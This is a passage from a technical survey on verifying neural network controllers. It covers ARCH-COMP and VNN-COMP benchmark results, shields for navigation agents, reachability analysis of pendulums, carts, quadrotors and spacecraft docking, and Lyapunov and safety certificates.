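- the distance to the nearest obstacle on the left, on the right, above and below
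- the agent's two coordinates
- the target's two coordinates

The network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons and four outputs, one for each direction. The agent moves in the direction with the highest output, and the value of that output sets the step length. A run fails if the agent hits a wall or an obstacle. The property requires every step towards an obstacle to be no longer than the distance to it.

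Mapless Navigation is a more realistic version with a simulated wheeled robot. Seven lidar readings, 30 degrees apart, give the distance to obstacles from left to right, and two more inputs give the distance and direction of the target. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its two outputs set the forward speed and the rate of turn, so the robot can drive and turn at the same time. Again, a run fails on collision, and the properties forbid movements towards a detected obstacle that is too close. (ARCH-COMP has a navigation task too, but it includes the robot's equations of motion.)

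Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 agents on each task with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, varying only the random seed that set the initial weights. On average, the agents reached the target in over 90 per cent of runs. The researchers then verified the five best agents for each task.

| Seed | Runs that reached the target | Collisions in 100 test runs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
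| 12 | 95.6% | 0 | falsified |
| 66 | 97.3% | 0 | falsified |
| 239 | 91.3% | 0 | falsified |
| 251 | 95.3% | 0 | falsified |
| 258 | 94.2% | 0 | falsified |

All the selected agents had inputs for which they would drive into an obstacle, although none had collided in testing. Corsi and colleagues also report that none of the hundreds of agents they analysed was safe over the whole input domain. These 2024 results are for very small networks and do not show what a different training method could achieve.

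Since no agent passed, the researchers added a shield, a separate program that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any action that breaks a rule. In Particle World this eliminated collisions but made each run 31 to 40 times slower to compute. To reduce the slowdown, the researchers used ε-ProVe to divide the input space into probably safe and unsafe regions, proved the safe ones with Marabou, and switched the shield off inside them. The slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. Although each network had only 32 hidden neurons, the proofs took about two hours per agent because Marabou had to check many regions instead of running one query. The unsafe part alone consisted of around 60,000 regions. For Mapless Navigation the researchers skipped the proofs and relied on ε-ProVe, so the guarantee is only probabilistic.

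A proof would also guarantee more in Particle World than in Mapless Navigation. In Particle World, the agent moves in a straight line in a direction in which it has just measured the free distance. If its sensors are accurate and no step is longer than that distance, the agent never collides, however long the run. A step-wise proof would therefore cover the whole run, which it would not do in CartPole. It would not do so in Mapless Navigation either, because an obstacle can stand between two lidar rays. At a distance of 1 metre, rays 30 degrees apart are about half a metre from each other, so the robot can fail to detect a chair leg or even a person. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that meets all their requirements might still collide.

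### Whether a counterexample can occur in a run

Zero collisions in 100 runs is limited evidence of safety, because an agent that collides in 3 per cent of its runs would still complete 100 without a collision about one time in 20. When Corsi and colleagues measured the same five Particle World agents again to evaluate the shield, all five collided without it, at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent. If these are percentages of runs, even the worst agent had a better than even chance of completing the first test without a collision. The falsified verdicts therefore pointed to a danger that exists in ordinary runs but that the first test had too few runs to detect.

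However, the inputs the verifier found may be impossible in the environment. In Particle World, the layout and the agent's position determine all four distance readings. With five layouts, the situations an agent can encounter in training depend on only four continuous numbers (its own coordinates and the target's), although the network has eight inputs. If a query lets all eight vary independently, almost none of the inputs it covers correspond to a real position in one of the five layouts. Some are impossible in any layout. For example, if both distances use the same scale, an agent 0.1 from the left-hand wall cannot have a free distance of 0.9 to its left.

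Lunar Lander has a similar problem. The two leg-contact flags are always 0 or 1 in the simulator, but a query that applies sensor noise to all eight inputs also covers a flag of 0.03. A counterexample that depends on such a value cannot occur in Gym.

Some of these inputs still matter, however. Many combinations of distance readings that don't occur in the five training layouts would occur in a sixth, and an agent that navigates without a map is meant to cope with new surroundings. Real sensors are also noisy and can produce slightly inconsistent readings. The property has to reflect where the agent will operate, because that determines which inputs are realistic.

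The shield's activity gives some indirect evidence of how often agents come near unsafe inputs. In Particle World, the five agents spent between 29 and 45 per cent of their steps in regions where the shield had to be on. These figures overstate the danger, because a region counts as unsafe if it contains a single unsafe input, and because the researchers merged neighbouring regions to speed up the lookup, which added some safe regions. A shield that was always on replaced between 5 and 11 per cent of the actions. That is still many times the collision rate without a shield, perhaps because an agent heading for a wall often tries again after the shield stops it, so one potential collision leads to many interventions.

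In Mapless Navigation, two of the five agents were near their unsafe inputs in 62 and 53 per cent of their steps, and the other three in between 1 and 4 per cent. All five had the same architecture and training procedure and had been selected for good performance, so these factors don't predict how often an agent will come near its unsafe inputs.

The size of the unsafe set doesn't predict how often an agent will act unsafely, because an agent does not visit its input space evenly. Gym starts every CartPole run with all four variables within 0.05 of zero. A policy that keeps the cart close to the centre may never reach a speed of 1 metre per second, in which case it would never encounter the toy counterexample. An engineer can test that state by placing the cart in it, but proving that the policy never gets there from a normal start requires the equations of motion.

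## Pendulums, carts and cars: checking the controller together with its physics

Closed-loop verification applies the equations of motion to every starting state in the initial set, so it can determine whether the cart ever reaches a state where the policy chooses a bad action. Six of the 12 tasks that Sasaki and colleagues describe have no more than six state variables and physics simple enough to examine by hand: a car with cruise control, a single and a double pendulum, a cart steadied by a rotating weight (TORA), a simple steered vehicle (the unicycle), and a closed-loop version of CartPole.

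### One cycle of reachability analysis

In each control period, a tool bounds the network's output over the current set of states, then propagates that set through the equations of motion. The result must also enclose the states between sampling times, because most properties must hold at every moment.

A one-dimensional example shows how error builds up. Suppose ẋ = u, and a controller reads x every 0.1 seconds and returns u = −x. In each period x changes by 0.1u, so its next value is 0.9x, and x shrinks towards zero in every run.

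If the initial set is [−1, 1], the controller's output also lies in [−1, 1], and interval arithmetic puts the next state, x + 0.1u, in [−1.1, 1.1]. The true set is [−0.9, 0.9]. The interval is too wide because it allows x = 1 and u = 1 together, although the controller returns −1 when x = 1. Each further cycle widens the interval by another 10 per cent. After 50 cycles, or 5 seconds, the interval is about [−117, 117], while the true set is about [−0.005, 0.005].

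Tools reduce this error by tracking how the output depends on the state. If a tool can show that u is always within 0.05 of −x, the next state is within 0.005 of 0.9x. Each step still adds error, but the controller's corrections now shrink the error from earlier steps, so the enclosure settles at a radius of about 0.05.

CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach compute the reachable states with Taylor models, which describe them by a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. CROWN-Reach combines these models with linear bounds on the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, sets that can have curved, non-convex boundaries, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) note in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. A box or convex polygon enclosing a non-convex set would also include points outside it.

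The other remedy is to split the initial set, because linear bounds fit a curved function more closely over a small piece. But if the error keeps growing, splitting requires too many pieces. With plain intervals, each piece in the example above still becomes 117 times wider in 50 cycles. Keeping every final piece narrower than 0.1 would take about 2,350 pieces, and equally fine splits in four dimensions would produce about 30 trillion. Practical tools therefore start with tight bounds and split only as much as necessary.

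### Results on the six tasks

The table gives running times in seconds. The verdict is "verified" unless otherwise noted, and a dash means the tool has no result. The second column gives the number of times the controller acts during the time the property covers.

| Task | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.12 | 0.49 |
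| TORA, stay within limits | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 |
| TORA, reach goal (sigmoid) | 10 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| TORA, reach goal (tanh) | 10 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Unicycle | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 20 | 4.1 | 0.65 | falsified, 0.03 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 20 | unknown, 5.6 | 67.3 | – | 824.7 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 20 | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | – | falsified, 0.39 |
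| CartPole | 500 | 227.2, smaller initial set | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |

The CROWN-Reach entry for CartPole is a guess based on the tool's results, which list an unknown verdict for a task called "Balancing" that is probably CartPole under another name.

All tools ran on the same server, but the times are only roughly comparable. Each team tuned its tool for each task, and CROWN-Reach analyses pieces in parallel, while JuliaReach ran its pieces for TORA one after another. The times also depend on the software version. JuliaReach's time on the "less robust" double pendulum fell from 40 minutes in 2025 to 14 minutes in 2026, after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries.

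immrax disagrees with the others on the single pendulum because it lets the controller act continuously instead of at fixed intervals. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) reported the same disagreement a year earlier, in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

### Cruise control

In the cruise control task, one car follows another along a straight road. Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which change as follows:

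- ẋ = v
- v̇ = a
- ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

Here c is the commanded acceleration. The actual acceleration approaches it with a lag of about half a second, and the last term represents air drag. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons sets c for the following car. Its inputs are the target speed (30 metres per second), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), the car's speed, the distance to the car in front and the difference in speed between the two cars.

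The lead car starts between 90 and 110 metres along the road at 32 to 32.2 metres per second, and brakes with c = −2. The following car starts between 10 and 11 metres along the road at 30 to 30.2 metres per second. All four tools verified that the distance between the cars stays at or above the required minimum, 10 metres plus 1.4 times the following car's speed, for the next 5 seconds.

The proof is less impressive than it looks, as a short calculation shows. It uses the competition's equations and ranges, but the competition report does not contain it. The smallest starting gap is 90 − 11 = 79 metres, and the largest required gap at the start is 10 + 1.4 × 30.2 = 52.3 metres. Ignoring drag, the lead car's speed after t seconds is at least

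32 − 2t + (1 − e^(−2t))

and the distance it covers is at least

33t − t² − (1 − e^(−2t))/2

After 5 seconds the lead car has slowed to about 23 metres per second and travelled 139.5 metres, or about 139 with drag. A following car that holds 30.2 metres per second travels 151 metres in that time. The gap is then 79 + 139 − 151 = 67 metres, almost 15 metres more than required. The gap is also large enough at every earlier moment, because it grows slightly at first, while the lead car is faster, and then shrinks.

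So a controller that does nothing, always returning c = 0, would pass, because drag would slow the car a little and leave slightly more room. To violate the property, a controller would have to command a steady acceleration of at least about 0.9 metres per second squared towards a braking car. The proof rules out such a gross error, but it does not show that the network brakes.

A longer horizon would make the task much harder to pass. If the lead car kept braking and the following car held its speed, the gap would fall below the required distance after about 6.6 seconds, and the cars would collide after just over 10 seconds.

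### TORA and the unicycle

TORA stands for translational oscillations by a rotational actuator. A spring connects a cart to a wall, and the cart slides without friction. A motor inside it turns an arm with a weight at the end, and the controller is supposed to bring the cart to rest by moving this weight. With x₁ and x₂ for the cart's position and velocity, x₃ and x₄ for the arm's angle and angular velocity, and u for the control input, the equations are

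- ẋ₁ = x₂
- ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 0.1 sin x₃
- ẋ₃ = x₄
- ẋ₄ = u

The first property requires all four variables to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. The initial set is a box with x₁ between 0.6 and 0.7, x₂ between −0.7 and −0.6, x₃ between −0.4 and −0.3, and x₄ between 0.5 and 0.6. The controller is a ReLU network that acts once a second.

Unlike in cruise control, doing nothing fails here, because the arm would keep turning at 0.5 to 0.6 radians per second and x₃ would exceed 2 in less than 5 seconds. However, a controller can satisfy the property without steadying the cart, which is the job TORA was designed for. With the rule u = −x₄, the arm would stop after one second, since x₄ + u = 0, and then stay still. The cart would keep swinging with an amplitude of about 1, well within the limit of 2, and without friction it would never stop.

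CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all verified the ReLU network, but they split the initial set to different degrees. CROWN-Reach divided it into 12 pieces, and JuliaReach needed 240 because it had trouble limiting the error from this network.

The other two TORA controllers each have three hidden layers of 20 neurons and act every half second. The cart starts with x₁ near −0.76 and x₂ near −0.44, and the controller must bring it within 5 seconds into a goal region where x₁ is between −0.1 and 0.2 and x₂ is between −0.9 and −0.6. All four tools verified both controllers, and JuliaReach did not have to split the initial set.

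The controllers in this task only have to change the cart's natural motion slightly, because the spring alone brings it to the goal or close to it. With u = 0, a cart that starts at the centre of the initial set is just inside the goal after 4.9 seconds, at x₁ = 0.17 and x₂ = −0.897. A cart that starts from the corner at x₁ = −0.77, x₂ = −0.45, x₃ = 0.54 and x₄ = −0.28 misses the goal by less than 0.01.

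The unicycle task requires much more steering. The vehicle has coordinates x₁ and x₂, a heading x₃ and a speed x₄:

- ẋ₁ = x₄ cos x₃
- ẋ₂ = x₄ sin x₃
- ẋ₃ = u₂
- ẋ₄ = u₁ + w

The disturbance w is an unknown error of at most 0.0001 in either direction. A network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons sets u₁ and u₂ every 0.2 seconds. The vehicle starts near (9.5, −4.5) with a heading of about 2.1 radians and a speed of 1.5. Within 10 seconds, x₁ must be within 0.6 of zero, x₂ within 0.2, the heading within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) and the speed within 0.3.

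In simulations, the vehicle reaches this goal only at the last moment, so the final enclosure has to be accurate. JuliaReach split the initial set into 21 boxes and computed the reachable set at exactly t = 10. Its usual enclosure is larger because it covers a short time interval and so includes slightly earlier states. JuliaReach also treated w as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run, although one this small can change the speed by only 0.001 in 10 seconds.

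### The single and double pendulum

The single pendulum is a ball on a massless rod that a motor can turn. It has a mass of 0.5, a length of 0.5, no friction, and gravity set to 1 instead of 9.81. With θ for the angle from upright and T for the motor's torque, the equation of motion is

θ̈ = 2 sin θ + 8T

The controller acts every 0.05 seconds. At the start, the pendulum leans by 1 to 1.175 radians (57 to 67 degrees) and is either still or falling at up to 0.2 radians per second. The property requires this angle to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start.

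To satisfy this property, the controller has to respond to the pendulum's state. If the angular acceleration is constant, the pendulum needs about −2.2 radians per second squared to get below 1 radian in time from the highest and fastest start. From the lowest start, the same acceleration would carry it past upright to −0.1 radians after one second, which violates the lower limit. The controller does not have to balance the pendulum, which may still be leaning or moving when the property ends after one second.

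CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the controller. JuliaReach used 12 boxes of unequal size.

The double pendulum has a second rod and ball at the end of the first, and a motor at each joint. With the same mass, length and gravity, its equations are

- 2θ̈₁ + θ̈₂ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) − θ̇₂² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 4 sin θ₁ = 8T₁
- θ̈₁ cos(θ₂ − θ₁) + θ̈₂ + θ̇₁² sin(θ₂ − θ₁) − 2 sin θ₂ = 8T₂

Each rod's motion now depends on the other's angle, speed and acceleration, so an enclosure that is too loose for one rod also widens the enclosure for the other. Both angles and both angular velocities start between 1 and 1.3, so both rods are already leaning far over and falling.

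The competition has two controllers for this task, and each faces a different property:

| | "Less robust" controller | "More robust" controller |
|---|---|---|
| Control period | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| Duration | 1 s | 0.4 s |
| Limits on all four variables | −1.7 to 2 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Verdict | verified by two tools | falsified by three tools |

These verdicts do not show that the "more robust" controller is worse, because no tool has a result for either controller on the other's property, and the second property is harder to meet. A rod that starts at 1.3 radians and falls at 1.3 radians per second has 0.7 radians of room under the first property, so a constant deceleration of 1.2 radians per second squared stops it in time. Under the second property it has only 0.2 radians of room and needs a deceleration of 4.2. A deceleration above 7 would also fail, because the rod would be swinging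 back faster than 1.5 radians per second before the 0.4 seconds are over.

The counterexample starts with all four variables at 1.3. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both used this corner, and JuliaReach detected a violation within 18 control periods, or 0.36 seconds. CORA and JuliaReach both plot the angular velocities of the violating run, which suggests that the controller pushes a rod back too fast rather than letting it fall over.

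The proof for the "less robust" controller took far longer than the refutation of the "more robust" one, because a refutation needs only one run while a proof must cover every run. CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach divided it into 72, which took about 11 seconds each on average. CORA returned "unknown" after only 5.6 seconds, using parameters its developers chose to balance precision against computation time, so it might still solve the task with more splitting or more precise settings.

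### CartPole over ten seconds

The closed-loop CartPole task differs from the Gym version in more than its method of verification. The controller sets a continuous acceleration for the cart instead of choosing between two fixed pushes. The pole is 0.41 metres long, and the cart's position x₁ ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 metres. With x₂ for the cart's velocity, x₃ and x₄ for the pole's angle and angular velocity, and f for the network's output, the benchmark's constants give approximately

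- ẋ₁ = x₂
- ẋ₂ = 2f
- ẋ₃ = x₄
- ẋ₄ = 30.6 sin x₃ − 6.2f cos x₃ − 0.2x₄

The cart starts within 0.1 metres of the centre and the pole within 0.1 radians of upright, and both velocities are at most 0.05. From 8 to 10 seconds after the start, x₁, x₃ and x₄ must all be within 0.001 of zero, which means the cart is within a millimetre of the centre and the pole within 0.06 degrees of upright.

The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a tool must bound the network 500 times to cover 10 seconds. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools fail because of this frequency, since each step can make the enclosure looser.

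The physics makes this worse because, according to the equations above, a small lean without control grows by about 11 per cent every control period, or by a factor of about 230 in one second. Any error in the enclosure grows at the same rate unless the tool can show how the controller would correct it. The enclosure then has to shrink to a hundredth of its initial width in position and angle and stay that small for two seconds.

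CORA is the only tool with a proof, which took 227 seconds. The proof covers a smaller initial set, with each of the four ranges cut to 40 per cent of its original width, leaving about 2.6 per cent (0.4⁴) of the original volume. Covering the full set would take 81 boxes of this size, three along each dimension. If each took as long as the first, the complete proof would take about five hours, but the outer boxes start further from balance and may be harder to verify.

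Even this partial proof establishes something that the step-wise checks of the Gym policies cannot. The policy that always pushes right passes the step-wise check but would fail the closed-loop task, because the cart would never settle at the centre. The closed-loop property is stricter than safety requires, since a controller that kept the pole upright indefinitely but let it wobble by half a degree would violate it. But the property sets no limits during the first 8 seconds, so it does not rule out a large swing or a collision with the end of the track before the cart settles.

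### Certificates: a long-run guarantee from one query

A certificate is a function of the state that satisfies a condition on every step, which gives a guarantee for the whole run without the long chain of enclosures. Because the condition concerns only one step, an ordinary neural network verifier can check it, provided the network file also contains the dynamics.

The classic example is a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. Let x⁺ be the state one control period after x. The decrease condition is

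V(x⁺) < V(x)

for every x in a chosen region except the target itself. Suppose that the region consists of all states with V below some number c. Each step lowers V, so a run that starts in the region can never leave it. If V and the dynamics are continuous and the region is bounded, the run also converges to the target.

In the one-dimensional example from the start of this section, x⁺ = 0.9x. With V(x) = |x|, V changes by −0.1|x| at each step, which is negative for every x except 0. This proves that every run converges to 0, with no limit on the number of steps, whereas plain intervals could not even show that the state stays bounded.

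The tool must still bound the difference between V(x⁺) and V(x), which can require splitting the range of x into pieces. With plain intervals, a piece from a to b (both positive) passes only if 0.9b is less than a. Covering the range from 0.01 to 1 takes 44 such pieces, and no finite number of pieces can reach 0. But the error arises in a single step and does not carry into later steps, so smaller pieces reliably reduce it.

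VNN-COMP has included Lyapunov tasks since at least 2024. Brix and colleagues describe that year's LSNC benchmark, which has two models of a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. In one, the controller receives the full state, and in the other, a second small network estimates the state from measurements. Both use a quadratic Lyapunov function and a shallow ReLU controller, and the file includes the sines and cosines of the quadrotor's motion. Each model has 20 instances, each covering a random part of the region of interest. To keep the instances solvable in the time allowed, the α,β-CROWN team scaled each input range to 50 per cent for the first model and 30 per cent for the second.

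The 2025 version, LSNC-ReLU, approximates the quadrotor's motion with a small network, so tools that cannot handle sines and cosines can use it. Applying a proof to the original equations would require a bound on the approximation error. Each instance covers a ring of states with c₁ < V(x) < c₂. If c₁ is above zero, the ring excludes the target, where V cannot decrease further. α,β-CROWN verified 68 instances and falsified the other 12, and Kaulen and colleagues list no results for any other tool.

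A stability proof needs verified rings that together cover the whole region down to a small neighbourhood of the target, so a single verified ring is only part of the proof. A falsified ring contains a state from which V does not decrease. This refutes the certificate, but the controller may still stabilise the system, because V might rise for one step and fall afterwards, or a different V might work.

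The cersyve benchmark uses certificates for safety instead of stability. In one common form, a function h marks a state as safe if h(x) ≤ 0, and must satisfy two conditions:

- If h(x) ≤ 0, the state x violates no constraint, such as a limit on position or speed.
- If h(x) ≤ 0, then h(x⁺) ≤ 0 too.

The second condition is called forward invariance. Together, the two conditions guarantee that a run from any state marked safe will satisfy the constraints at every step, however long it lasts. If the lead car kept braking, the cruise control policy that does nothing could not have such a certificate for its initial set, because the gap would eventually become too small.

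According to Kaulen and colleagues, cersyve contains nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Each task has two certificates, one after initial training and one after fine-tuning. The input set is the entire bounded state space. This description implies 18 instances, but the competition results cover only 12, of which α,β-CROWN verified six and falsified six. That would fit six tasks in which the first certificate fails and the fine-tuned one holds, but the report gives only totals.

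CORA settled 11 of the 12 correctly but had one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The penalty for this left it with −40 points, behind NNV, which settled only three.

A verified safety certificate can still be useless. If h were positive everywhere, it would mark no state as safe, and both conditions would hold because they would never apply. The verification result therefore has to include the size of the set that h marks as safe and a check that this set contains the system's starting states.

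## Aircraft, spacecraft and a mobile robot: what makes a closed-loop task hard

The remaining five ARCH-COMP tasks involve a quadrotor, an airplane, a rotating rigid body, a spacecraft and a wheeled robot. The fastest proof took about two seconds and the slowest almost an hour, and the spacecraft task still has no full proof. These differences depend only partly on the number of state variables. They also depend on the property being verified and how the controller was trained.

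The table gives the 2026 running times in seconds. As before, the verdict is "verified" unless noted otherwise, and a dash means the tool has no result.

| Task | State variables | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | 9.5, smaller initial set |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | – | falsified, 1.9 |
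| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | falsified, 0.9 | 7.2 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown, 95.0 | – | – | 7.5, smaller initial set |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |

### The quadrotor and attitude control

A quadrotor is a small helicopter with four rotors. Its 12 state variables are three coordinates, three velocities, three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) and three rates of rotation. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons adjusts the thrust and the torques for roll and pitch. The quadrotor starts level and not rotating, but each coordinate and each velocity can be anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. The controller must bring the altitude into the range 0.94 to 1.06 within 5 seconds and hold it there.

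CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds and divided the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove it only for coordinates and velocities between −0.004 and 0.004, which is 1 per cent of the original width in each of six dimensions. Covering the full set would take 10¹² boxes of that size, or about 300,000 years at 9.5 seconds per box.

CROWN-Reach's developers cut the ranges of the three coordinates into eight parts each and the range of one velocity into two. Cutting all six ranges into eight parts each would have produced 8⁶ = 262,144 pieces and taken about ten days at the tool's average speed. The coordinates do not appear on the right-hand side of any equation of motion, so they influence the flight only through the network. Most of the splits therefore probably tightened the bounds on the network rather than those on the physics.

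However, the property itself does not require 12 dimensions. If a controller always set both torques to zero, the quadrotor would stay level, and its altitude z would follow

z̈ = u₁/1.4

where u₁ is the thrust beyond what hovering requires. Only the altitude and the vertical velocity would then matter. The quadrotor might drift sideways by up to 2 metres in each direction, but the property sets no limit on that. The task is high-dimensional only if the network uses the other variables.

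Attitude control has half as many state variables: three angular velocities and three numbers that describe a rigid body's orientation. The network, which imitates a known nonlinear controller, sets three torques every 0.1 seconds. The body must avoid a small box of states for 3 seconds. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach each took no more than 8 seconds to verify this, although immrax has a conflicting result.

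The times are probably short partly because the initial set for attitude control is only 0.01 wide in each dimension. The reduced quadrotor set that JuliaReach could handle is about as small, at 0.008 wide in six dimensions. The width of the initial set seems to matter at least as much as the number of variables.

The difficulty of a task also depends on the verification method. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) reports run times for an existing method that encodes the physics and the network together as a mixed-integer linear program. With retrained controllers, 10 steps of attitude control took between 5,800 and 7,200 seconds, while 20 steps of TORA, which has four state variables, took about 2 to 3 seconds. The unicycle also has four state variables, but each step took over 200 times as long as in TORA. Its equations multiply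 the speed by the sine and cosine of the heading, whereas TORA has a single sine term. For attitude control, a network with four times as many neurons took only 3.5 per cent longer, which suggests that the physics accounted for most of the run time.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP tasks, which replace continuous motion with one straight-line step per control period. No tool solved the quadrotor, and CORA also failed on the airplane and attitude control. The researchers attribute the last two failures to CORA's representation, which requires more computation as the number of state variables and the size of the network increase. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA verified the quadrotor and attitude control in continuous time. The tool's settings or the change to discrete time may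 also have contributed.

### The airplane: twelve variables and a false property

The airplane has as many state variables as the quadrotor, but checking it took only seconds. A network trained by behaviour cloning sets three forces and three turning moments every 0.1 seconds. The model is simplified, with the mass, the moments of inertia and gravity all set to 1. The airplane starts at the origin without rotation, with each of its three velocities and three angles anywhere between 0 and 1. Its sideways position and all three angles must stay between −1 and 1 for 2 seconds.

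CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all falsified the property. In JuliaReach's counterexample, all six variables start at 1 and the airplane drifts too far sideways within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds.

The equations of motion show that the network pushed the airplane towards the limit in this run. With all three angles at 1 radian, the velocities combine to a sideways speed of 1.27. Gravity acts vertically, so without any force from the controller the airplane would keep that speed and cross the limit after 0.79 seconds. With the network in control, it crossed sooner. A steady opposing force of 0.81, less than the airplane's weight, would have stopped it in time. The falsified verdict therefore points to a fault in the controller, unlike in the VerticalCAS cases where no network could have met the property.

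Extra variables add little work to a single simulation, because each one adds only another equation to solve. A proof, however, would have had to cover a box of width 1 in six dimensions. In the discrete-time comparison, neither CORA nor CROWN-Reach could compute a usable enclosure for the airplane. The refutation was also quick because the violation occurs at the highest corner of the initial set, which is an obvious starting point. If only a few starting states in the interior had led to a violation, random simulations could easily have missed them.

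### Spacecraft docking: simple motion, no full proof

In the docking task, a spacecraft called the deputy approaches another, the chief, in two dimensions. The task comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning Benchmark Environments for Aerospace Control Systems* (2022) by Umberto Ravaioli and colleagues. According to *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), these benchmarks included docking in two and three dimensions, and docking with an underactuated satellite, which cannot control every direction of motion independently. All three used the Gym interface and already had a speed limit that depends on the distance to the chief.

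The environments were designed for training agents rather than proving properties about them. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) describes a version in which the agent receives a penalty that grows the further it exceeds the speed limit. Arriving at more than 0.2 metres per second counts as a crash. ARCH-COMP turned the speed limit into a property that must hold for every run.

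With the chief at the origin, x and y for the deputy's position, and Fₓ and F_y for the thrust, the equations are

- ẍ = 3n²x + 2nẏ + Fₓ/m
- ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

The mass m is 12 kilograms. The chief orbits the Earth at a rate of n = 0.001027 radians per second, or about once every 102 minutes. These equations are linear. A network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the thrust once a second.

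The property requires the deputy's speed v to satisfy

v ≤ 0.2 + 2nr

for 40 seconds, where r is its distance from the chief. *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (2024) explains that 0.2 metres per second is the maximum docking speed, and that the slope 2n relates to the ellipses a spacecraft can follow without thrust. One such path is x = A sin(nt), y = 2A cos(nt), which satisfies both equations. On this ellipse the speed is never more than 2nr, so a deputy that simply circles the chief always obeys the limit.

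At the start, x and y are each between 70 and 106 metres, and both velocities are between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. CORA returned "unknown" after 95 seconds. JuliaReach proved the property for the same range of positions but with both velocity ranges halved. Simulations suggest that the controller also obeys the limit from the full initial set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the lack of a full proof to the nonlinear property, which is unique in the competition.

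Another possible explanation, which the competition report does not mention, is the thin margin between the starting speed and the limit. At the corner nearest the chief, r is 70√2, or about 99 metres, so the limit is 0.403 metres per second. The highest starting speed is 0.28√2, or 0.396 metres per second, which leaves a margin of only 0.007.

If the deputy at this corner heads straight for the chief without thrust, it breaks the limit after about 11 seconds, because the limit falls as the distance shrinks. A braking force of about 0.008 newtons would be enough to prevent this, but a forward thrust of 0.08 newtons would break the limit within one second. A tool cannot prove the property if its bounds on the network's output allow that much forward thrust, even if the network actually brakes.

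With the velocities halved, the highest starting speed is 0.198 metres per second and the margin is 0.205 metres per second, 28 times the original margin. The speed limit is still as nonlinear, so its form alone does not prevent a proof. However, the smaller initial set also makes the enclosure tighter, so JuliaReach's result does not show that the margin was decisive. A test with the original initial set and a slightly higher limit would help separate these effects.

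CORA's result suggests a third cause, which is growth of the enclosure. Its developers report that the enclosure "explodes over time" although the simulations look stable. An enclosure that grows this much would cross almost any useful speed limit, linear or not, so the limit could not be verified. None of the four tools that supported the discrete-time version in *Closing the Loop* reached a conclusion either.

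Small changes to the task can determine whether a controller passes verification. The speed limit in *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* is based on distance from the edge of a docking zone with a 10-metre radius. This lowers the limit at the nearest corner of the ARCH-COMP starting set to 0.383 metres per second, so the fastest starts in that set would violate it before the controller acts. Training runs in that study also began at no more than 80 per cent of the limit, while the ARCH-COMP set includes starts at 98 per cent.

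Even a full proof would cover only the beginning of the approach, because a deputy that obeys the speed limit is still more than 80 metres from the chief after 40 seconds. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) covers the whole task with certificates, which have to show both that the deputy respects the speed limit and that it eventually docks. The paper uses this task partly because existing methods had failed to verify these properties.

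### Navigation: one task, two controllers

The navigation task keeps the physics and the property fixed and changes only the controller. The robot moves like the unicycle, but without the disturbance. Every 0.2 seconds, a network sets the robot's turn rate and acceleration, both between −1 and 1. The robot starts at rest within 0.1 metres of the point (3, 3) on each axis. After 6 seconds, it must be within 0.5 metres of the origin on each axis, but it does not have to stop there. A square obstacle between 1 and 2 on both axes lies on the straight line from start to goal, so the robot has to go around it.

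Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons. The standard controller comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and the robust one from set-based training, which updates the network using sets of states instead of single states. *Closing the Loop* also lists both networks, and CORA again verified the robust one faster, in 7.4 seconds compared with 265 for the standard one.

### How set-based training works

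*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) developed the method for supervised learning. Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to an algorithm with two networks: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates the future reward. Each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm replaces the observed state by a box of all states within a distance ε in each coordinate.
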